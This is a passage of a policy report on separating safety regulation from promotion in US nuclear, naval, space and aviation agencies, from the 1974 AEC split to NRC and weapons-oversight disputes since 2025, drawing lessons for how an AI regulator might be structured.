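Part of the development budget probably also paid for safety research, which 54 managers on the development side supervised. If so, the AEC spent more on safety than the regulators' share suggests. But this arrangement supports the senators' most serious complaint, that the regulators were "wholly dependent" on the development side for research staff and facilities. The new regulator was to have $125.4 million for running costs in fiscal 1975, including $53 million for safety research that it would control itself. The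 total for the year before was $54.4 million.

### What the Senate committee changed

The administration's bill separated regulation from promotion but left the regulator largely unchanged. The AEC would have become the Nuclear Energy Commission, with the same commissioners and regulatory division. The senators feared that this would preserve the old weaknesses, so they rewrote the regulatory half of the bill. House and Senate negotiators then settled the final text, which created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

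| | Administration's bill | Senate committee's version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Sitting AEC commissioners stay on | The Senate must confirm every member | Kept |
| Party balance | No rule | At most three of the five from one party | Kept |
| Expertise | No rule | Members to include experts in reactor safety, health and the environment | Dropped |
| Safety research | ERDA or contractors do it | The regulator has its own research office and staff | Kept |
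| Information | ERDA helps set research priorities | ERDA must give access to information and facilities | Kept |
| Access to the commissioners | One director of regulation supervises the staff | Three directors report directly | An executive director supervises, but office heads may go directly to the commissioners |
| Defects in plants | No rule | Companies must report them or face civil or criminal penalties | Kept, with civil penalties only |
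| Abnormal events | No rule | The regulator tells the public within 5 days | Within 15 days |
| Technical help for objectors | None | The regulator supplies reports and considers requests for new studies | Dropped |

The changes to research and information mattered most for technical independence. ERDA kept the big laboratories, so the NRC still had to buy much of its research from an agency that promoted nuclear power, but NRC staff now chose the questions and managed the work. The senators also wanted ERDA to run the long-delayed Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor mainly for the NRC. The reactor ran its first test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. ERDA could no longer approve its own showpiece, the breeder reactor, because any new demonstration reactor on the electricity grid now needed an NRC licence.

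Congress enacted a weaker form of direct access to the commissioners. The AEC had needed a powerful director of regulation because its commissioners spent so much time on development. The senators reasoned that commissioners who only regulated could supervise that work themselves, and that a single director might keep disagreements from reaching the commissioners. Congress put a manager back between the commissioners and the staff, but forbade the manager to stop the heads of the main offices from reporting directly to the commissioners.

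People who wanted to contest a licence gained the least from the split. Gross cites an estimate that properly opposing a plant cost about $100,000, while a utility might budget between $500,000 and $1 million for its side. The Senate had voted to let the regulator pay some objectors' costs and supply them with technical experts, but the House negotiators refused both. Chet Holifield, who in 1957 had wanted to give the AEC's safety advisers "some teeth", now warned that expert help for objectors would cause "inordinate delays".

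The U.S. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* and declared that separating regulation from the agency's other work was in the public interest. President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle. About 1,970 AEC employees moved to the NRC and 6,320 to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Ford chose an AEC commissioner, William Anders, as the NRC's first chairman.

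Gross doubted that the split would change much, because the staff would still settle most questions with the company before the public hearing, and many of the same people would do the work. She was mainly concerned with whether citizens could influence a decision, and she was largely right about the new law in that respect. She thought it was too early to tell whether the NRC would set stricter limits.

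### Three Mile Island and the new regulator

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open on a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment held and little radiation escaped. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

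The Kemeny Commission reported in October that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy had survived in the NRC. Its members thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety, and they criticised its reluctance to apply new standards to plants it had already licensed. They concluded that the NRC, as then organised and staffed, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

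However, some of the NRC's failures had little to do with promotion. Its staff had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the subject of the emergency cooling dispute, and paid less attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no serious damage. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC got a clear warning to the operators at Three Mile Island. Poor communication is enough to explain this failure, whether or not anyone wanted to protect the industry.

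The Kemeny Commission also found that nobody was clearly in charge of the NRC and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chairman more power in 1980. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, the NRC had been independent for only four years and still used many of the AEC's people and rules. The accident is therefore good evidence that a split does not quickly change how regulators think, but weaker evidence about a split's effects over decades.

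The accident itself changed the regulator a good deal. The NRC issued no new full-power operating licences until August 1980. It demanded better operator training, clearer control rooms and plans for evacuating nearby towns, and it stationed more inspectors permanently at plants. It also created an office to study minor incidents, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach other operators. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because utilities had seen that one company's accident could hurt them all.

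The NRC's later record is mixed. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. This was a credible limit because it cost a large company a great deal of money.

In late 2001, NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor had dangerous cracks and prepared to order it to shut down by the end of December. The company objected, and the staff let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had agreed to the delay largely to save the company money. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, but its staff still had to deal with a company that would lose money from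 a shutdown.

### A regulator with no stake in nuclear power's success

Other critics think the split made the NRC too cautious. Rod Adams, who writes Atomic Insights and invests in nuclear companies, argues that the law lets the NRC consider only the hazards of nuclear power, not the possibility that rejecting a reactor will leave people short of electricity or keep an old coal plant running. He thinks the 1974 Act probably did more than any other law to slow nuclear power down.

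Nuclear power grew much less than Congress expected. The Senate committee reported a forecast of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the NRC regulated 94 commercial reactors in 2025. Utilities began cancelling plants in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand slowed and construction costs and interest rates rose.

Later approvals also suggest that the NRC was not the only obstacle. Ponangi and Lutz count 14 combined licences, which allow a company to build and run a reactor. Companies have finished only two of those reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and dropped or postponed the others mainly because of cost. The NRC's rules account for some of that cost, but faster approval alone would not have got most of these reactors built.

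Adams's point about coal is stronger. Coal smoke kills people every year, and a regulator that ignores those deaths could make the public less safe by blocking a reactor. Congress partly accepted this argument in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. Under this mission, the NRC is supposed to consider the harm delay can cause, but it isn't judged by how many reactors companies build.

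### The NRC's independence since 2025

In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the 1974 split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The NRC was judging itself, but many governments had come to accept the principle of separation. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the United States ratified in 1999, requires an "effective separation" between nuclear regulators and bodies that promote or use nuclear energy.

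President Trump has since made the NRC less independent of the White House. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their important rules for White House review. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said his dismissal violated the law. The remaining commissioners may expect to lose their jobs if they delay something the president wants, even if nobody threatens them.

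In his main order on the NRC, issued in May 2025, Trump argued that the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks while ignoring the harm from having too little nuclear power, an argument close to Adams's. He told the NRC to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to decide on applications to build and run new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation, and to cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. The AEC had tried to keep that committee's 1956 warning about the Detroit reactor confidential.

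A deadline need not weaken a safety limit. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, taking about 18 months instead of the expected 27. Better organisation could explain this, as the staff had begun to speed up reviews before Trump's order. The NRC also publishes its safety evaluations, so outside engineers can check whether the staff skipped anything. A fixed deadline becomes dangerous when an application raises a question that only a long experiment can answer, as happened in the Detroit case. The regulator must then be free to refuse the licence or suspend the deadline.

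Another part of the order affects the NRC's technical independence more directly. When the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already tested a reactor design, the NRC must review it quickly and consider only risks that those departments have not addressed. If their tests were thorough, repeating them would waste time. But the Department of Energy, which inherited ERDA's work in 1977, promotes nuclear power, and Congress created the NRC's research office so that the regulator would not have to rely on a promoter's findings.

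The Department of Energy was also under pressure to move fast. Trump told it to approve at least three test reactors by 4 July 2026, and in August 2025 it chose 11 projects from 10 companies. Ponangi and Lutz call this pace unprecedented for the department. In January 2026 NPR reported that officials had rewritten the department's safety directives for these reactors and shared them with the companies, but had not published them. According to NPR, the new versions cut many security requirements and loosened groundwater protections.

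The Department of Energy has long approved its own research reactors, so it did not take this authority from the NRC. But private companies developing reactors for sale can now start with approval from the department, which promotes nuclear energy, and then ask the NRC to accept much of the department's review.

| Question | The NRC as Congress designed it | Changes since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The president appoints commissioners with the Senate's consent and may remove them only for listed faults | The president dismissed a commissioner without giving a public reason |
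| Who sets the budget? | Congress; since the 1990s the companies it regulates have covered most of the cost through fees | Trump ordered limits on the fees for reviews that miss their deadlines |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | The NRC's own staff and research office, with access to the energy agency's laboratories | The NRC must rely more on tests by the Department of Energy and the Pentagon |
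| Can the body stop a reactor, or only advise? | It can refuse a licence or close a plant | It keeps this power but has less time to decide |
| Who sees its findings? | The public sees safety evaluations, and Congress receives reports of abnormal events | The NRC still publishes, but reviewers at the Department of Energy do more of the early work |
| Who can waive its rules? | The commissioners | The commissioners, but the White House now reviews major changes to the rules |

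The answers to the first and third questions have changed most. The NRC remains a separate agency with its own staff and the power to refuse a licence, so it is still far more independent than the AEC's regulatory division was. But the legal protection for commissioners is weaker now that a president has dismissed one without giving a reason. Outsiders now have more reason to ask whether the NRC would refuse a licence the White House wanted it to grant.

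### The nuclear agencies as models for AI

People who want to regulate AI have drawn different lessons from this history. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (2024). António Guterres, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The NRC only regulates, while the international agency has a dual mandate to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to inspect countries to check that they are not diverting material to weapons.

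In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic praise the arrangement that existed before the split. They argue that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear technology to private companies under a single federal regulator, and that this framework helped the United States innovate and lead "safely and securely" for generations. They want similarly clear, centralised federal rules for AI to help American companies compete with China.

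The case for one set of national rules is reasonable, since companies can plan more easily when they know whose approval they need, but it is a weaker argument for having one agency both promote and regulate an industry. The AEC regulated commercial reactors for only about twenty years, and most of the country's experience of running large ones came after Congress separated the two jobs, so the good safety record of those later decades is not evidence that the original arrangement worked. The 1954 Act helped start a new industry, but so did the subsidies, free fuel and government insurance that came with it. A government could offer AI companies similar support without letting the same officials set the safety limits.

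Copying the NRC would also be difficult. The NRC began in 1975 with nearly 2,000 people who had already spent years reviewing reactors, and with a law that forbade anyone to run a commercial reactor without a licence. A new AI regulator would have to recruit its experts from the companies it regulated or compete with them for staff. The Pentagon would probably also ask for an exemption, since Congress left nuclear weapons and naval reactors outside the NRC's control.

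## Weapons plants and naval reactors, which the 1974 split left out

The regulator that Congress split from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 took over only civilian reactors. The weapons plants went to the new energy development agency and then, in October 1977, to the Department of Energy, whose officials both ran the plants and decided whether they were safe. Ponangi and Lutz explain that any "person" who runs a reactor needs a federal licence, but the legal definition of "person" excludes the Department of Energy and its contractors. The president can exempt the Pentagon too.

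The law still describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the weapons plants. Sosson (2026) quoted the phrase on a slide for the department in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. These plants resemble military AI more closely than power stations do because they supply the armed forces, secrecy keeps most outsiders from checking the work, and officials who want to go faster can argue that delay helps an enemy.

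### The weapons plants by the late 1980s

At the height of the Cold War, the United States had 16 major weapons sites and dozens of smaller ones, according to AllGov's *Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security*. Private companies ran them under contract. By the end of the 1980s, four of the largest had become national scandals.

The Fernald plant, near Cincinnati, processed uranium and let uranium dust escape over nearby farms. Federal officials admitted in 1988 that the government had known about the releases for decades, and in 1989 it agreed to pay $78 million to settle a lawsuit by the plant's neighbours.

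Savannah River in South Carolina made plutonium and tritium for warheads. In 1988 congressional investigators released a 1985 memo by a scientist at Du Pont, which ran the site. The memo listed about 30 serious reactor incidents since 1957, none of which the public had heard of. Department officials blamed a habit of secrecy dating from the wartime bomb project. Du Pont replied that it had reported the incidents to the government when they happened. If so, the department already had the information but lacked a safety office that would act on it.

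Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and for much of the later arsenal. Documents the department released in 1986 showed that officials had deliberately let radioactive iodine escape in December 1949 to test ways of detecting Soviet plants, without telling people downwind. The site holds about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked.

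At Rocky Flats, near Denver, workers shaped plutonium into the cores of bombs. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which belonged to another part of the government, to look for evidence of crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental offences and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

Cleaning up Rocky Flats cost about $7 billion and Fernald about $4.4 billion. Cleanup at Savannah River will take decades more. In 2025 the department estimated that finishing Hanford would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. The government has also paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical costs to people who fell ill after working on nuclear weapons.

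Self-regulation did not cause all of this damage. Any method of making plutonium leaves dangerous waste, and much of the worst disposal dates from the 1940s and 1950s, when private chemical companies were careless too. The department's response to outside checks is better evidence of the effects of self-regulation. Until a judge ruled against it in 1984, the department maintained that the federal hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems in its production reactors, partly because the contractors knew more than its own staff.

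James Watkins, a retired admiral who became Secretary of Energy in 1989, said the department had assumed it could not both produce enough weapons material and protect health and the environment. The Pentagon now argues for responsible AI on the opposite assumption, that safety and speed support each other. Both assumptions can be true in different places. A broken reactor makes no plutonium, so managers had a reason to keep reactors working, but they could let waste leak for decades without losing production.

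### A safety board that can only advise

Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor the Secretary of Energy, who remained in charge of safety at the weapons plants. Congress did not put the plants under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2023) reprints the law that governs it. The president, with the Senate's consent, appoints five nuclear safety experts to five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. None may work for the Department of Energy or have a significant financial tie to it or its contractors. The Safety Board can hire up to 130 staff, station inspectors inside secret sites, demand documents and testimony, and set reporting requirements that are "binding upon the Secretary". It also reviews the design of each new plant before construction begins, but it may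 not delay construction. It has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, although it may see any information about them that it needs.

The Safety Board's main tool is the formal recommendation. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), it must send the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version. It then publishes the recommendation, and the Secretary has 45 days to publicly accept or reject it. The Secretary must produce a plan for carrying out an accepted recommendation and give reasons for rejecting one. If the Safety Board repeats a rejected recommendation and the Secretary rejects it again, the Secretary must tell Congress.

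This gives the department a political reason to listen. According to AllGov's undated profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. It has since rejected one, on protecting workers at Savannah River from a large release of tritium. The Safety Board responded by requiring yearly reports on safety improvements there.

The Secretary can accept a recommendation and carry it out slowly, so a record of accepted advice does not show how much the advice changed. In 2026 the Safety Board was still waiting for work the department had promised in response to a 2020 recommendation on the department's nuclear safety rules. Advisers may also recommend only what they expect the Secretary to accept. Even so, the arrangement gave Congress and people living near the plants a source of technical judgement that did not depend on the department's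 goodwill, as long as the Safety Board had members and could see the work.

### Empty seats and refused documents

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has not had all five of its members since before the Covid pandemic, according to its Office of the Inspector General (2025). It needs three members for a quorum, without which it cannot take most formal decisions. It lost its quorum in October 2023 and again in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left two members. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reports that the term of the acting chair, Thomas Summers, ended on 18 October 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027.

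Congress had tried to prevent this. A member whose term has expired may stay on if leaving would deprive the Safety Board of a quorum, but Summers could not use this rule because the board had already lost its quorum. The chair may also issue recommendations for up to a year after the board loses its quorum if another member agrees, which became impossible once Lee was the only member. The law also requires the president to nominate a replacement within 180 days of a term's end or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. As of July 2026, President Trump had announced no plans to nominate anyone, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

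The Safety Board's main problem was not money, since the White House asked for $45 million for it in fiscal 2027, more than the $42 million Congress had provided the year before. Its staff also kept working through the government shutdown that began in October 2025. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites, had sent most of its federal staff home while contractors continued nuclear work.

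The department then began to restrict what the Safety Board could see. On 10 March 2026 Sosson and an NNSA official told site managers to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Safety Board's authority, and to withhold all draft standards. They argued that the Safety Board was an adviser with a limited remit, that its job was to review rules already in force, and that the department had to protect its internal deliberations.

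Lee disputed this point by point in her letter of 29 April (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). She argued that the law gives the Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board itself considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. The department had made similar claims in a 2018 order, and Congress had changed the law to stop it. One of those changes forbids the Safety Board to publish the department's confidential deliberations, which would make little sense if the Board had no right to see them.

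Lee has the stronger argument about drafts. The department is right that the Safety Board cannot direct operations and that a large site includes buildings with no nuclear defence work. But if the department alone decides which requests fall outside the board's remit, it can keep the board away from the problems it least wants to discuss.

By the end of June the department had explicitly refused eight requests, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the most serious in its history. Several refusals concerned work at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, and at the Nevada test site. The Safety Board could not complete a review of the electrical testers at Pantex. A faulty tester could send a current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA had also approved permanent exemptions from basic safety requirements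 for two Pantex facilities, but it refused to hand over the supporting technical reviews because they were "intended strictly for internal purposes". Without those reviews, outsiders could not judge whether the exemptions were justified.

The department was meanwhile rewriting those rules. On 13 August it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives and cancelled four others, and said it was replacing procedural compliance with accountability for results. In November, lawmakers wrote to the department's inspector general to ask whether contractors had drafted any of the changes and what safety analysis supported them (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Some of the old directives may well have been useless paperwork, but the Safety Board's engineers could not say which, because the board had asked to see drafts and had not received them.

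The public also sees less, because the Safety Board has stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it works with the department on checking documents for sensitive information. In September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators voted unanimously to warn the president of an "urgent threat" to workers and communities (nuclear-news, *New Mexico lawmakers warn of 'urgent threat' over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls*, 2026). The dispute over Nevada was still open on 23 November (Neugeboren, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, 2026).

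### How the Navy runs its own reactors

The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, usually called Naval Reactors, is the best evidence against splitting promotion from safety. Captain, later Admiral, Hyman Rickover set it up in 1948 and ran it until 1982. The programme designs the reactors, has them built, trains the people who run them, writes the operating rules and inspects the ships. The Safety Board has no authority over it.

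The programme's director has unusual protection. An order that President Reagan signed in 1982, which Congress later made law, sets an eight-year term, so the director is more likely to still be in the post when a shortcut goes wrong. Eight people had held the post by 2024. The director is normally a four-star admiral and works for both the Navy and the Department of Energy, with direct access to their secretaries. Because responsibility for reactor safety also runs through a civilian department, the Navy cannot easily push the director aside to get a ship to sea sooner. The two secretaries can end the term early by acting together.

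The director's staff also know the technology well enough to argue with contractors. In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 people, roughly half of them engineers, and few layers of management separated them from the director. Two laboratories work only for the programme. Its representatives in the shipyards report to headquarters, not the yards. Future operators train on working reactors before they join a ship, and the director interviews every officer who applies. This control over recruitment matters because the Department of Energy's weapons side could legally overrule its contractors but often lacked people who knew when to do so.

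Outsiders review the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examine new naval designs, but they can only advise and cannot refuse a licence. In 1991 Congress's auditors looked at the programme's land sites and found no significant problems, when their reports on the rest of the Department of Energy were severe.

By 2003 the Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. American power stations had by then run for about 3,000 reactor-years, with one large core melt at Three Mile Island. If naval reactors had the same accident rate of one in 3,000, the chance of seeing no accident in 5,500 reactor-years would be

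e^(−5,500/3,000) ≈ 16%.

The Navy's record is therefore good but does not by itself prove that its reactors were safer than civilian ones. If the 1966 fuel melt at the Detroit reactor also counts, the chance falls to about 3% and the evidence becomes much stronger. Either way, the comparison is rough because naval reactors are smaller and often run at low power.

A better comparison is the Army, which also ran its own reactors outside civilian licensing. Ponangi and Lutz count eight that it operated between 1957 and 1976. The operator sent a summary of the hazards to the AEC, whose staff reviewed it in private and gave permission to operate. One of the Army programme's reactors, SL-1 in Idaho, exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. A worker had lifted the central control rod too far by hand, and the design allowed that single rod to start a runaway reaction. The Army and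 the Navy had similar legal freedom, so that freedom alone cannot explain the Navy's success. The Army is now planning new reactors under its own permits in its Janus programme.

Naval Reactors has had failures too. In 2014 the Navy discovered that sailors at its reactor school in Charleston had been sharing exam answers for at least seven years, and it removed at least 34 of them. Its inspectors had missed the cheating in the part of the programme it controlled most closely.

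### Submarine safety after the Thresher

A reactor can also endanger a submarine by shutting down. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and sprayed sea water over electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the boat without power. The crew could not blow enough water out of the ballast tanks to rise. Naval Reactors later developed a faster way to restart a reactor after a shutdown. Its count of reactor accidents does not include the Thresher.

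Within two months the Navy began a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out or bring a flooding boat back to the surface. For each part, the shipyard must keep physical evidence of what it is made of, who tested it and what they found, not just a signed statement that the work was good.

The Navy divides authority over these parts among three groups within its ship engineering command. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and engineers hold technical authority. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that he held this technical authority. A safety and quality office audits both the shipyards and the Navy's own staff.

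Suppose a valve fails a strength requirement, and replacing it would delay a submarine by two months. The programme manager may want to accept the valve but has no power to do so. The engineers can reject it, or accept it with a limit on how deep the boat may dive. The auditors check that the evidence supports that decision before they certify the boat. All of these people work inside the Navy and ultimately answer to the same commander. This form of internal independence works by denying the power to grant a waiver to the person who would suffer from the delay.

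The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963 and has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Losses had already become rarer after 1945, so better designs and training explain some of the improvement. SUBSAFE can also weaken with time. After a run of quality problems in the 1980s, the Navy reviewed the whole programme and gave the auditors a separate office.

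The Navy's safety checks depend on evidence that can be faked. For about three decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma faked strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. Three Navy groups checked one another's work, but all of them relied on the foundry's results.

### What the Columbia board learned from the Navy

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had seen foam come loose on many earlier flights and had come to regard it as a repair problem.

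The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA had been warned about its safety offices for decades. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but the programmes they oversaw still funded them. After the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety chief with direct authority across the agency. NASA appointed one without that authority. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended central funding for the safety offices, but NASA did not provide it.

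NASA then gave up some of its technical knowledge. It handed most shuttle work to one company under a 1996 contract, experienced NASA engineers changed jobs, and the agency cut tens of thousands of government inspection points. A 2002 task force found that NASA had no safety body able to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

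A NASA team spent the second half of 2002 examining SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, and finished its *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) six weeks before Columbia was lost. The team later visited Naval Reactors, as the *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes. Knowing about a better arrangement did not protect the shuttle while its programme managers still controlled the safety requirements.

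The Columbia board compared NASA with the Navy's Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE programmes. It admired Naval Reactors for its training, for recording why each requirement existed, and for expecting staff to voice minority opinions. SUBSAFE rarely waived its rules, while the shuttle programme had waived requirements for 3,233 of its 4,222 most critical parts. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. The board also found that SUBSAFE was fairly well protected from budget pressure, while a shuttle manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule.

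In its summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board called for a technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for the schedule or programme costs. A separate safety office would directly command safety staff throughout the shuttle programme. The board did not recommend moving safety out of NASA, and its proposed division of responsibilities closely resembled SUBSAFE's.

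The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had some reason to think well of the Navy. Its chairman was a retired admiral, and its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had spent 33 years at Naval Reactors headquarters, where several of its support staff had also worked. But its finding of a funding problem at NASA did not depend on the comparison with the Navy, since auditors with no such ties had described the problem in 1990.

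### Why the outcomes differed

All three nuclear and naval programmes kept responsibility for safety inside the organisation that produced the weapon or ship, but the answers to the six questions differ between them.

| Question | Weapons plants | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the safety head? | The president appoints the Secretary, who runs the plants, and the Safety Board, which advises | The director serves eight years; two secretaries must act together to end the term | The Navy, which keeps technical and safety heads apart from programme managers |
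| Who sets the budget? | Congress; the Safety Board has its own money | Congress, through both the Navy and the Department of Energy | The Navy, not the manager of a particular submarine |
| Who holds the technical knowledge? | Mostly the contractors | The programme's own engineers and laboratories | The Navy's engineers, with test results from suppliers |
| Can the body stop work, or only advise? | The department can stop work; the Safety Board only advises | The director can stop a reactor | It can refuse to certify a boat for deep diving |
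| Who sees its findings? | The department; the Safety Board informs Congress and the public, but has seen and published less since 2026 | The Navy and the Department of Energy; the civilian regulator reviews designs | Mainly the Navy |
| Who can waive its rules? | Department officials | The director and headquarters engineers | The technical authority, not the programme manager |

The weapons plants were weaker on knowledge and waivers. The Safety Board gave the department better access to independent advice and gave the public information about the plants, but it did not change who made the decision. Since 2025, the president and the department have reduced that benefit without repealing the law, by leaving board seats empty and refusing requests for documents.

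SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors handle waivers differently. In SUBSAFE, the person under pressure to deliver cannot relax the rule. The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both delivering reactors and setting their limits, so the programme depends much more on the quality and long tenure of one person. Rickover chose his staff himself and stayed for over three decades. Congress can copy the director's eight-year term, but that does not guarantee a director as good as Rickover.

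Who suffers from a mistake also matters. A submarine's crew live within metres of the reactor, and if the reactor fails, the Navy loses an expensive ship. Foreign governments could close their ports to nuclear ships after an accident. At Fernald and Hanford, much of the harm fell on neighbours without their knowledge, often years later. The Navy therefore had a stronger self-interest in following its safety rules than the weapons managers had in following theirs. Failures of military AI can likewise hurt either its users or people outside the armed forces.

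Naval Reactors also had a narrow task. It ran a few related designs for decades and could learn from each one before building the next. SUBSAFE's rules cover properties that engineers can measure, such as the strength of a weld. The Pentagon's AI office deals with hundreds of uses, and a supplier may replace the underlying model within months. A technical authority for AI would need enough staff to retest systems as they change, and the power to keep the old version in service until the tests are done.

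## Later separations in US aviation and offshore drilling

The United States has also tried to end dual mandates in two civilian industries. In 1996 Congress removed some of the promotional wording from the duties of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but did not split the agency. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department began splitting its offshore drilling agency into three. If conflicting tasks were the main cause of weak safety decisions, those decisions should have improved a little at the FAA and much more in offshore drilling.

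### The words Congress changed in 1996

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA to regulate air commerce so as to promote both its development and its safety. On 11 May 1996 a fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The cargo included old oxygen generators, which become very hot when they go off, and a maintenance contractor had packed them without their safety caps. The cargo hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher. Accident investigators had asked the FAA to require both after a similar fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided the benefit did not justify the cost.

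Any regulator has to reject some precautions as too expensive, but an agency with a duty to promote airlines could not easily persuade the public that it had weighed the costs fairly. Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider the FAA's two duties. Congress did so that October in a section of *104th Congress Public Law 264* titled "Elimination of dual mandate".

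| Part of the FAA's duties | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | None stated | "safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulating air commerce | To promote its development and safety | To promote its safety |
| Civil aeronautics | Promote, encourage and develop it | Encourage and develop it, including new technology |
| General duty of the FAA's head | Encourage civil aeronautics and air commerce | Encourage civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

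The FAA therefore still had to encourage the industry, and the heading above its general duty still began with "Promotion". The House had voted to remove promotion from that duty as well, but the negotiators chose the Senate's milder wording. In their report to Congress, they wrote that they wanted to address "public perceptions" of a conflict and did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions".

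The next section of the same law may have done more for safety. It let the FAA keep safety information confidential if airlines had volunteered it and disclosure would discourage them from sharing more. Pilots and airlines could then report near misses with less fear of publicity, and the FAA could learn about a hazard before it caused a crash. American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Better equipment and training also contributed, so it is hard to say how much the reports helped. The confidentiality also reduced the public's ability to check the FAA.

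### How Boeing approved parts of its own aircraft

A manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design meets its safety standards before airlines can fly it. The FAA has long let some of the manufacturer's engineers make these findings on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported directly to it. In 2009 it let Boeing bring them into a unit that the company managed. Boeing chose these "authorised representatives", paid them and decided on their promotions. Around 45 FAA employees oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 people.

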